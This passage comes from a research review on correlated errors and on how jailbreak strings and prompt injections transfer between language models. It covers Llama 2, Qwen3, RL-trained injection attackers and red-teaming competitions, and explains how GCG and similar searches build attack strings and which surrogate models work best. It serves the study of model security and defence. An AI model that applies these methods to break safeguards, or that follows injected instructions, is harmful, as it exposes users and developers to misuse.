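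*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) had applied nearly the same measure to 37 models. Every pair of models gave the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and Anthropic's models, the smaller Llama models and the larger Llama models formed separate clusters. The Llama result suggests that models of similar size within a family may be more alike than models of very different sizes.

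Kim and colleagues estimated how much each kind of relationship matters with a regression on the 60,726 Hugging Face pairs. It starts from 0.398, the predicted agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different base architectures. A shared company adds 0.066 and a shared architecture adds 0.076. Each standard deviation of extra difference in size subtracts 0.0215. Accuracy also matters, with an additional effect when both models are accurate. The coefficients give these predictions:

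| Pair of models | Predicted agreement on errors |
|---|---|
| Different company and architecture, average accuracy | 0.398 |
| Same company | 0.464 |
| Same company and architecture | 0.540 |
| Same company and architecture, sizes one standard deviation further apart | 0.519 |
| Different company and architecture, both one standard deviation more accurate | 0.448 |
| Different company and architecture, both two standard deviations more accurate | 0.543 |

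Shared lineage increases agreement, but unrelated models already agree a good deal. Agreement rises from 0.127 by chance to 0.540 for a pair with the same company and architecture, and about two thirds of that increase is present in pairs that share neither. Two very accurate models from different developers agree on their errors about as often as two average models from the same developer. These are predictions from a regression that explains only a third of the variation between pairs, so the prediction for a particular pair can be far off.

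On Helm, a shared company added 0.022, while raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added about 0.136. For the résumés, Kim and colleagues measured how each model's ratings differed from human ratings, then correlated those differences between models. The correlations were high, but the estimated effect of a shared company was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

These were ordinary mistakes on exam questions and résumés that nobody had designed to make a model fail. Models learn most of their facts in pre-training, while refusals come largely from safety training, so two sibling models could share many factual errors and still differ in which jailbreaks work on them. The measure also leaves out how often both models fail. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) multiply the probability that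 both models are wrong, given that at least one is, by the probability that they give the same answer when both are wrong. Kim and colleagues measured the second probability. The first matters more for jailbreaks, because two models can both give dangerous instructions without using the same words.

### Why accurate models agree on their mistakes

Weak models get many questions wrong, including easy ones, and often choose almost arbitrarily among the wrong answers. A more accurate model's remaining errors are more likely to be on questions where one wrong option looks right. This is close to Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that hard inputs cause shared errors, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not adjust for it. Some answers counted as errors may be correct. Bradley found seven questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and in six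 of them the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards and estimated how difficult each answer option was. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, however, two clusters remained that seemed to reflect the models' origins, such as a common developer or family, rather than their accuracy or the subject of the questions.

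Adjusting for difficulty can also hide a monoculture. If every model in the sample misses a question because of a gap in their shared training data, the adjustment treats the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, their errors looked almost unrelated, and the correlation appeared only as the researchers added models from other developers. They also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain any pattern of shared errors. Leaderboards alone therefore can't show how much agreement comes from shared lineage. Controlled experiments that vary lineage are better evidence.

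For someone who spreads risk across developers, the cause of shared mistakes may matter less than the size of their effect. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

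In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. The firms hired worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory would suggest. They hired best when they used the latest models from several developers. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random, but their higher individual accuracy more than made up for it.

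### Newer models

Several studies from 2026 compare models within and across families or developers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared 15 models from nine developers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three Gemini models judge which of two answers was better. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained probes on 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. These probes are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to tell true claims from false ones.

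| Study | Error correlation, same family or developer | Error correlation, different |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.528 | 0.459 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.402 | 0.380 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, one type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, another type | 0.42 | 0.35 |

These correlations measure whether two models are wrong on the same items, so they are not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' percentages. The two results are consistent, though, since changing the developer or family lowers the correlation only somewhat, if at all.

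Capability made a much bigger difference. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the leading models' errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of five small open-weight judges. Adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the correlation among the leading models, but the adjustment used the small models' errors to measure difficulty, and these may be a poor indicator of which comparisons are hard for the best models.

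Even a real fall in correlation may not reduce joint failures much, because the joint rate also depends on how often each model is wrong. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, with one type of probe, two probes from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, against 8.9% for two from different families. With the other type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families slightly increased joint failures.

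Suppose two sibling models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. By the earlier formula for the correlation of yes-or-no outcomes, both accept 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.36 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate, unrelated model lowers the correlation to 0.26 and the share of false claims that both accept to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 26% of false claims, that share rises back to 9.8%.

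Larger groups have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average error correlation of 0.391. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation, gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

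Chen adds that correlations between pairs can't determine how often a whole group fails. Three models that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two, could all be wrong together on a quarter of questions or on none. In a larger test, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate Chen predicted from the pairwise correlations. That estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems.

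Choosing models that write differently can slightly reduce wrong majority answers. Tieman and Markou measured how differently 38 models write by checking how well a compression program could shorten their combined answers. Groups of five chosen for diversity on this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

### Avoiding joint errors with a single dataset

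In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked whether a developer with a single dataset can train several accurate classifiers that rarely all fail on the same input. If each of k classifiers had its own independent dataset and failed on a given input with probability q, all of them would fail with probability qᵏ. For three classifiers and q = 0.1, that is one in a thousand.

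They proved that a single dataset of ordinary size can't always achieve this. Suppose a rare group of qualified applicants makes up a share p of the population. If the dataset contains none of them, every classifier trained on it may reject them, however many the developer trains. A dataset of t/p examples misses the group with probability (1 − p)^(t/p), which is about e^(−t) when p is small. Reducing this probability to 1% requires t ≈ 4.6, and reducing it to 0.1% requires t ≈ 6.9. In general, the amount of data must grow at least in proportion to log(1/γ), where γ is the acceptable chance of a joint failure.

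Other errors come from random choices during training, such as the starting parameters. Training again on the same data with new random choices can then help. Cohen and colleagues proved this for methods that are pointwise replicable, meaning that if the random choices stay fixed, a new dataset changes the prediction on any given input with probability at most ρ (here not a correlation). When q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of datasets:

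P(all k fail) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and three classifiers, this guarantees a joint failure rate of at most 2.7% for at least 90% of datasets. That is much weaker than a guarantee of one in a thousand, and replicable methods need a lot of data. For a small number of classifiers, Cohen and colleagues recommend dividing the data among them instead. Developers of model families, however, usually train every size on the same corpus.

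They also considered classifiers that share a pretrained model and differ only in later training. Suppose half of possible pretrained models lead to a 20% failure rate on some input and the other half to none. Two classifiers built on separate pretrained models both fail with probability 0.1² = 0.01. If they share a pretrained model, the probability is half of 0.2², or 0.02, even if their later training is independent. Repeating only the later training cannot in general remove a blind spot that comes from the shared model. The theorems cover yes-or-no classification of a fixed input, not attacks on language models. However, a developer who prunes one large model into several sizes and safety-trains each separately may well face the same difficulty.

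## Llama 2: attack strings that did not pass between the 7B and 13B models

An attack built against one model may exploit a peculiarity of that model alone, unlike the accidental mistakes on leaderboards. Llama 2, an open-weight family that Meta released in 2023, was an early opportunity to test whether such attacks also work on other models in the same family. In one study of its 7B and 13B chat models, no attack that broke one model also broke the other. In another, almost a third of the attacks that broke the 13B model also broke the 7B.

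### How a search finds an attack string

An attack string is a run of tokens that an attacker adds to a harmful request. Anyone who has a model's parameters can compute how probable the model makes any given answer, including the first words of an answer that complies. Suppose the attacker has several requests xᵢ, each with a compliant opening yᵢ. The search looks for the string s that minimises

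L(s) = −Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, s)

L is low when the model is likely to start complying with all the requests. A model that has started to comply often continues, because it picks each new token to fit the text so far.

The parameters also provide a gradient, which estimates how L would change if the numbers that represent each token changed slightly. The software can only swap whole tokens, so it uses the gradient just to choose promising replacements. It tries many of them, keeps the best and repeats the process hundreds or thousands of times. The resulting string usually looks like gibberish. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) works this way.

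L depends only on the model under attack. If the string also works on some other model, that is a by-product of the search.

### Why people expected wide transfer

Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023 in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They optimised strings on many requests and several models at once, including the 7B and 13B sizes of Vicuna, a chatbot built by fine-tuning Meta's models. Some of the strings also made the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude produce forbidden content, although the researchers did not have those models' parameters.

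Many people concluded that anyone with a modest open model could use it to prepare attacks on almost any other model. If so, those attacks should work especially well on models that share its lineage.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) disputed this in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, a revised version of which appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. They reproduced part of the 2023 results, including transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They attribute their different conclusion mainly to testing a wider range of models. They also reported results for the best of three strings when repeating the 2023 experiment, as its method required, but averaged all three in their own experiments. The average better shows how reliably the method works, though an attacker who can try several strings may care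 more about the best one.

### Four pairs of siblings

Meade and colleagues used 13 open models and 25 harmful instructions. For each source model they made three strings, each optimised on all 25 instructions at once, and tried them on the other models. They allowed up to 24 hours per string, and their searches averaged about 1,730 steps, compared with 500 in the 2023 study. They used Llama-Guard, a classifier from Meta, to judge whether the answers were harmful.

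Some models answer harmful requests without any attack, so the researchers measured the increase:

increase = max(0, success rate with the string − success rate without it)

The table gives the average increase in percentage points for the four families that they tested in two sizes.

| Family | Smaller model, own strings | Larger model, own strings | Smaller to larger | Larger to smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
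| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 29.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma, 2B and 7B | 50.7 | 44.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna, 7B and 13B | 65.3 | 41.3 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Guanaco, 7B and 13B | 54.7 | 60.0 | 2.7 | 24.0 |

The strings made on the 7B Llama 2 model succeeded in 22 of 75 attempts on that model and in none on the 13B. This is a fair test of transfer, because the strings clearly worked on their source model. The reverse test is much less informative. Two of the three strings made on the 13B never worked on it, and the third worked on three of the 25 instructions, for an overall success rate of 4.0%. A string that barely works on its source model can't be expected to do much on a similarly resistant one.

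Such strings can still work on easier targets. Those made on the 13B Llama raised the rate of harmful answers by 20 percentage points on Koala-7B, a chatbot from another developer that answered 32% of the instructions harmfully without any attack. They did not raise it on the 7B Llama, which was easier to break than the 13B but far more resistant than Koala.

The Gemma result is more worrying for developers. Strings from the 2B model broke the 7B in 10 of 75 attempts, and they added between 9 and 22 points on five other sets of instructions. Strings from the 7B added at most 1.3 points on the 2B in any of these tests. The 2B was therefore a useful surrogate for the 7B, although the attack lost most of its effectiveness in the transfer.

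Meade and colleagues also optimised three strings on both Llama sizes together. Two of them failed on both models, so the averages of 18.7 on the 7B and 12.0 on the 13B imply that the third broke the 7B on 14 instructions and the 13B on nine. The two models therefore shared a weakness that the searches on one model alone didn't find. The joint search requires both models' parameters, so a developer can prevent it by keeping the larger model closed.

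### Whether safety training separates siblings

Six of the 13 models, the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models, went through preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between answers to train a model to favour the better one. The other seven had only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.

Attack strings made on other models seldom worked on the preference-optimised models but often worked on the fine-tuned ones. Meade and colleagues also tried two attack methods other than GCG, including one that produces fluent text, and with both methods, strings made on Vicuna transferred poorly to preference-optimised models.

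Fine-tuned models were also easier to attack directly. In one comparison, 100 steps of GCG added at least 40 points on the fine-tuned models and nothing on the 7B Llama. The researchers made one of these fine-tuned models by training the unaligned Llama 2 7B on the chat version's answers. It gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests, but GCG broke it quickly. Imitating a teacher's refusals evidently does not reproduce its resistance to attack, so a developer who distils a small model this way could get one that looks as safe as its teacher in ordinary tests but is easier to attack.

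These results suggest that thorough safety training could keep models of different sizes in the same lineage from failing on the same attacks. The two Llama 2 models might have had similar weaknesses after pre-training, and safety training might then have removed most of them, leaving only a few that differ between the sizes.

The other model families fit this explanation less well. Both sizes of Vicuna had only fine-tuning, yet hardly any attack strings transferred between them, though the strings worked well on the models they were made for. Transfer can therefore fail without strong safety training. Gemma had preference optimisation and still showed the most transfer from a smaller to a larger model, so preference optimisation doesn't always prevent transfer.

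It is also unclear whether preference optimisation made the models resistant. Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3B model on the same data with and without preference optimisation, and GCG broke both versions equally fast. They suspect that the model was too small or the data too limited for preference optimisation to work well. But several of the resistant models had also undergone extensive red-teaming, in which people look for harmful answers so that the developer can train against them. Llama 2's resistance may come from the amount of safety work rather than the training method.

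### A stronger attack on the same two models

Li, Wang and Mao (2025), in *LARGO*, attacked the same Llama 2 chat models and found considerable transfer between them. Their method freely adjusts the numbers that represent the tokens instead of replacing one token with another, so it can follow the gradient directly. The model itself then turns the result into readable text, and the method repeats these two steps until the text succeeds as an attack. The strings read like harmless passages about topics such as office software or a late delivery.

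The researchers made a separate string for each of 200 requests. To measure transfer, they tested another model with only the strings that had worked on the source model. They did the same with GCG for comparison. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and the success rates on the source model.

| Made on | Tried on | GCG | LARGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B | 12.50% (5 of 40) | 31.37% (32 of 102) |
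| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | 5.13% (4 of 78) | 13.10% (11 of 84) |
| Phi-3 4B | Llama 2 7B | 0.92% (1 of 109) | 12.03% (19 of 158) |
| Phi-3 4B | Llama 2 13B | 0.92% (1 of 109) | 7.59% (12 of 158) |

Attack strings transferred from the 13B model to the 7B model at a rate of 31.37%, the highest in the study. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that similar architectures make transfer easier.

Part of the disagreement with Meade and colleagues comes from how the two studies treat strings that fail on their source model. Meade and colleagues include them, which lowers the average, while the other study leaves them out. As a share of all 200 requests, LARGO's transfer is 16% from the 13B to the 7B and 5.5% in the other direction. GCG's shares are 2.5% and 2%, close to the zeros that Meade and colleagues found with the same attack. These shares are lower bounds, because some strings that failed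 on the source might have worked on the target.

The attacks also differed in strength. LARGO succeeded on 42% of requests on the 7B and 51% on the 13B, so it had many more working strings to transfer. Its task was easier because each string needed to work for only one request, and its strings were 200 tokens long instead of 20. When Li and colleagues required a single string to work across many requests, success fell to 22% on the 7B and 20.5% on the 13B. Shortening the single-request strings to 50 tokens reduced success on the 7B to 13%. Attack strength also helped predict transfer in a later comparison of 380 pairs of models.

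The judge in the LARGO study was more lenient. It counted any answer that contained keywords from the request and no stock refusal phrase as a success. A stricter judge based on GPT-4 reduced LARGO's success on the 7B from 42% to 28%. If transfer fell in the same proportion, the 31.37% would become about 21%. But leniency can't explain most of the gap. When Meade and colleagues repeated their analysis with a judge that only checked for refusal phrases, success on the source model rose to 44% for the 7B Llama and 12% for the 13B, but transfer was still only 1.3% from the 7B to the 13B and zero in the other direction.

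The remaining possible explanation is the space in which the search runs. Li and colleagues believe that their method finds weaknesses in how models handle meaning, which different models are more likely to share than reactions to particular odd tokens. The comparison with GCG offers some support. With the same string length, judge and counting rule, LARGO's transfer rates between the Llama models were about two and a half times as high as GCG's. But LARGO also produced readable text and was much stronger on the 13B, and the experiment doesn't separate these advantages from the effect of the search space.

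Readable text alone rarely broke the models. Passages that the method generated from random numbers, without optimisation, succeeded on 2% of requests on the 7B and 2.5% on the 13B, or about four and five requests. Chance could therefore explain only a few of the 32 transfers to the 7B, but a larger share of the 11 transfers to the 13B.

### From the larger model to the smaller

LARGO transferred best from the larger Llama to the smaller one, but an attacker with a small open release usually wants to use it to attack a larger model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found a similar asymmetry between two unrelated models in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They made 10,000 GCG strings per model, and the strings made on a 1B Llama 3.2 model worked better on the less resistant Qwen2.5 3B than Qwen's strings did on Llama.

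They explain transfer with the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Strings that moved a model's activity further away from refusal were more likely to transfer. A search on a resistant model may have to find strings with a larger effect, which would then be more than enough for a weaker model.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the Llama 2 results, because it depends on which model is more resistant, and that differed between GCG and LARGO. In the LARGO study, GCG succeeded about twice as often on the 7B as on the 13B, while LARGO succeeded more often on the 13B. It may only make sense to call one model more resistant than the other for a particular attack.

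The 7B Llama was also not clearly the best surrogate for attacking the 13B. LARGO strings made on the 7B broke the 13B on 11 of the 200 requests, and strings made on Phi-3, a 4B model from Microsoft, did so on 12. Each string from the 7B was more likely to transfer, but Phi-3 was so easy to attack that it supplied almost twice as many strings. An attacker who can download either model would have gained little from the shared lineage. Llama 2 is an old family, and this comparison covers only two of its sizes. Researchers have since tested prompt injections from a small Qwen3 model on several larger ones.

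## Qwen3: prompt injections made on a small model and tried on larger ones

The Llama 2 studies tested jailbreaks, where the person writing to the model wants the forbidden answer. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, and the model follows them instead of its user's. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, made injections on the 4B model of Alibaba's Qwen3 family, then tried them on larger Qwen3 models and on closed models from three other developers. The injections kept between about a third and three quarters of their success rate against the larger Qwen3 models but mostly failed against the closed models.

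### Checking what the agent did

An agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, and software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a retrieved email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, separated only by special markers. The model has to infer from context which instructions to follow.

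*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a set of simulated environments, also called AgentDojo, for testing agents against prompt injections. The environments cover office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack, and they came with 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. Each test combines a user's task with an attacker's goal, which the software inserts where an outsider could plausibly write. In one test, the user asks who else is coming to an event, and the calendar contains an instruction to email a stranger.

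When the agent has finished, a program checks the environment for signs that the attack worked, such as an email sent to the attacker's address. An agent that announces the email without sending it doesn't count as compromised. This check is more reliable than the judges in the Llama 2 studies, which classified text. But a model that is bad at using tools can look secure because it fails to carry out the injected instructions. Hofer and colleagues suspect this of Google's Gemma3-4B, which resisted more injections than Qwen3-4B but also completed fewer ordinary tasks.

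The researchers chose five user tasks and four attacker goals in each of the four environments, which makes 80 task-goal pairs. Their main attack on Qwen3-4B was GCG, the token search from the Llama 2 experiments. It placed 15 optimised tokens before the attacker's goal and 15 after it, and left the goal in plain words. They optimised each single-task injection for one pair, and each universal injection, which used the same 30 tokens around any goal, on 18 training pairs. They ran every search four times and tested each result six times, because agents do not always behave the same way.

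### From 4B to 235B

Hofer and colleagues ran the transfer test on 20 of the 80 pairs and selected cases in which the injection had worked on Qwen3-4B. The retained share in the table is the injections' success rate on each model divided by their success rate on Qwen3-4B.

| Model attacked | Single-task | Share retained | Universal | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | | 47.5% | |
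| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 40% | 36.0% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 40% | 29.6% | 62% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 35% | 22.3% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 3% | 7.7% | 16% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 4% | below 2% | below 5% |

The largest Qwen3 model has almost 60 times as many parameters as the source model, though it uses only 22 billion of them per token. Even so, single-task injections worked on it about as often as on the 32B model. The reasoning version was slightly more resistant, but with only 20 task pairs, the gap between 24.4% and 21.7% could easily be chance.

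Universal injections transferred better. This makes sense, since tokens that have to work for many tasks can't depend on the details of one. However, the four searches produced only four universal injections, so a single unusually good one could account for much of the difference.

### Selected cases and plain instructions

Across all 80 pairs, GCG succeeded on Qwen3-4B only 23.0% of the time with single-task injections and 24.1% with universal ones. The source rates in the table are much higher because Hofer and colleagues left out injections that had failed. If the 20 pairs are typical and the omitted injections would fail on every model, the selected injections make up 23.0/61.3 = 37.5% of the single-task set, and the whole set would succeed against the 235B model about 0.375 × 24.4% = 9% of the time. The same calculation gives 15% for universal injections. The higher figures still apply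 to an attacker who first discards injections that fail on the small model.

Selection could also make transfer look worse than it is. An injection that works 10% of the time has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in six trials. Injections like this that succeed at least once have an average measured rate of 21%, about twice their true rate. If the source rates come from the same trials used for selection, they are somewhat too high, and the retained shares are too low.

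A bigger uncertainty is how much the optimised tokens contributed. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026), which followed the same test protocol, reports that the attacker's goal succeeded against Qwen3-4B 11.2% of the time without any optimised tokens around it. According to Hofer and colleagues, such plain instructions worked about 25% of the time on Slack and 20% in banking, but almost never in the other two environments. When calculating transfer rates, they did not subtract the successes that plain instructions would have had on the larger Qwen3 models. Meade and colleagues did make this kind of subtraction for Llama 2. Some of the apparent transfer within Qwen3 may therefore come from models obeying almost any instruction they find, rather than from a shared reaction to the optimised tokens.

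### Related models or easier targets

Hofer and colleagues conclude that GCG injections are largely specific to a model family. Their experiment can't fully establish this, because all the related targets were open-weight models and all the unrelated ones were commercial models with stronger defences. An unrelated open model about as resistant as Qwen3-32B would have been a better comparison.

Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash partly fill this gap. Chen and colleagues found that a handwritten template succeeded against it 23.6% of the time and their automated attack 58.0%, so it isn't especially resistant to injections. The Qwen injections still rarely worked on it, which suggests that lineage matters. Their failure on GPT-5 is less informative, since even attacks made directly on GPT-5 seldom succeed. GPT-5 often asks a clarifying question instead of acting, which stops an injection regardless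 of which model it was made on.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether prompt injections made on OpenAI's GPT-5-nano transferred to other models. One test used a single attacker goal with 16 banking tasks, and the other used eight combinations of task and goal from all four environments.

| Model attacked | One goal, 16 banking tasks | Eight mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 48.3% |
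| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 55.8% |

In the banking test, the injections worked better on OpenAI's models than on Google's, as expected if lineage matters. In the mixed test, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most vulnerable of the four models. Both tests are small, but they show that a shared developer does not reliably predict how well injections transfer, and that one goal or a few tasks can reverse the ranking.

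### Why Qwen3 differs from Llama 2

Selection does not explain why Qwen3 siblings shared more failures than the two Llama 2 models did. None of the 22 GCG successes on the 7B Llama carried over to the 13B. If 40% had, there would have been about nine, though all 22 came from only three strings. The difference in size doesn't explain it either, since the 13B Llama is less than twice as large as the 7B.

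One possible reason is distillation. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) confirms that the 4B model learned from a larger one. It first trained on answers that teacher models had written. Then it wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each token towards those of the teacher, either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B. Hofer and colleagues therefore tested their injections on the two sizes that served as teachers. A student trained to match a teacher's probabilities might well react to strange input as the teacher does. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba also used large-to-small distillation for a later family that reads images.

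The report describes models that can answer with or without written reasoning, but Hofer and colleagues tested a separate reasoning version of the 235B model, which had further training.

Llama 2 is not a clear example of a family without distillation either. According to Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), the chat models were trained partly by rejection sampling, in which a model learns from the best of several sampled answers. Those answers can come from a larger model in the family. Imitating the 7B Llama's answers did not pass on its resistance, so students may pick up a teacher's weaknesses more easily than its defences. Neither Meade and colleagues nor Hofer and colleagues tested this.

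The kind of attack may matter more. A jailbreak has to overcome training against a particular kind of content. The injected goals in AgentDojo are mostly actions that an agent routinely performs for its user, such as sending an email, so the attack only has to make the agent act for the wrong person. All Qwen3 sizes had closely related training in following instructions and using tools, so they could plausibly share a weakness in judging whose instructions to follow. Llama 2's training to refuse harmful requests would not necessarily have removed such a weakness.

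A third possible explanation is the amount of safety training, which was extensive for Llama 2. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists five aims for the last stage of Qwen3's reinforcement learning: following instructions, following formats, matching human preferences, using tools, and handling specialised tasks. The list doesn't include refusing harmful requests or resisting injected instructions. Alibaba may still have trained for safety in other ways, but Llama 2's safety training could have removed common weaknesses that remained in Qwen3.

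The data can't separate these three explanations, because the two families differ in all three respects. They also can't separate distillation from the rest of Qwen3's shared lineage, since every Qwen3 model in the experiment has the same tokenizer and pre-training corpus. Trying injections made on the 32B model on the 235B would help isolate the effect of distillation, because neither model is among the students the report lists. If those injections transferred as well as the ones from the 4B, distillation would probably not be the main cause.

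### Attacking the target directly

To judge how useful a surrogate is, Hofer and colleagues also attacked the target directly with TAP, a search method that requires no access to the target's parameters. One language model writes injections, a second scores the target's responses, and the first then revises the most promising attempts.

| Model attacked | GCG, made on an open model | TAP, made on the target |
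|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.0% single-task, 24.1% universal | 44.6% single-task, 45.2% universal |
| GPT-5 | below 1% | 4.5% single-task, 4.7% universal |

In the Qwen3-4B row, both methods attacked the model directly, and the one without access to its parameters did almost twice as well. Against GPT-5, direct attacks were still weak but clearly better than transferred ones, and over repeated direct attempts Universal TAP succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs. *Automated Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Agents*, Hofer's 2025 master's thesis, had reported a similar result for transfer, with injections from small open models succeeding on GPT-5 less than 2% of the time.

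The comparison does not separate the value of access from the quality of the search. GPT-5 wrote TAP's injections, and it is far more capable of producing them than a token search. When the researchers replaced it with GPT-5-mini, universal TAP's success on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, well below GCG's. The cross-model test used only GCG injections, so it does not show how well TAP's readable text would transfer from Qwen3-4B to the larger Qwen3 models. In the Llama 2 experiments, readable strings from the LARGO method transferred better than GCG's. Transfer to GPT-5 looks less likely, because the false claims of authority that worked on Qwen3-4B mostly failed on GPT-5. The injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like ordinary parts of a document.

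The gradient, which can only be computed with the model's parameters, was of little use. On the Slack and office tasks, GCG succeeded about 33% of the time when it proposed random replacements, compared with 25% when the gradient guided them. The main advantage of a downloaded model may be that nobody sees the failed attempts. AutoInject, the automated attack by Chen and colleagues, improves its injections by querying the target up to 260 times per task pair, which a developer could notice. Its success rate reached 42.5% on Qwen3-4B and 11.5% on GPT-5-nano, where no handwritten template exceeded 1.6%.

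For Qwen3 itself, using the 4B model as a surrogate mainly saves computing power. Alibaba published the parameters of the 235B model too, so an attacker with enough hardware can make injections on it directly. Hofer and colleagues did not try this, so we don't know how much less effective injections made on the 4B are.

### Practising on weaker models

Experiments on newer models have found a more powerful way to use a weaker model from the same family. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4B Qwen3 model to write injections, rewarding it whenever one worked. The trained attacker carries over to the next target and writes new injections for each case instead of reusing a fixed string.

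This kind of training can't start if every attempt fails. The attacker writes a group of K injections for each case and learns by comparing successes with failures. If each injection succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group contains both is

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

A group of ten injections has about a 1% chance of including at least one success when one injection in a thousand works, and about a 40% chance when one in twenty does. The untrained attacker never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna or the more resistant GPT-5.6 Terra, so it learned nothing. Yin and colleagues therefore trained it against weaker OpenAI models first. They tested it on AgentDyn, a successor to AgentDojo with 560 injection tests.

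| Models used in training, in order | Model attacked | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| Terra | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

Learning on a weaker model helped the attacker only if that model was not too weak. The attacker learned to beat GPT-4o-mini, but what it learned there almost never worked on Luna, so it had little success to build on. A developer's weakest release may therefore pose less danger to its strongest model than a mid-strength release does.

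The attacker trained only on OpenAI models, but it also worked on models it had never trained on. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 47.3% of cases on OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Luna, 35.5% on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, 21.8% on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 95.4% on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The OpenAI model was more vulnerable than Meta's or Google's but much less than DeepSeek's, so the target's resistance seems to matter more than its relation to the training models. Training on another developer's models might have worked just as well.

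Yin and colleagues then trained the attacker further on Muse Spark 1.2, which raised its success rate per attempt on that version from 14.2% to 61.9%. Its success rate on Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta describes as more resistant to injections, rose from 6.7% to 45.4% without any training on that version. The two versions probably share weaknesses, although the extra training may also have made the attacker better in general.

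The attacker only needs to send text to the practice models and see whether the injections work, so a developer can't prevent this kind of attack by keeping its smaller models closed.

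## Red-teaming competitions: whether attacks pass from weak models to strong ones

In a red-teaming competition, people attack a system with its owner's permission and win prizes for the weaknesses they find. Competitions in 2025 and 2026 collected tens of thousands of working attacks on AI agents, most of them presumably written by people rather than found by a token search like GCG. The organisers then tried samples of these attacks on other models. Attacks that had broken the most robust models often worked on less robust ones, but attacks that had broken weak models rarely worked on strong ones.

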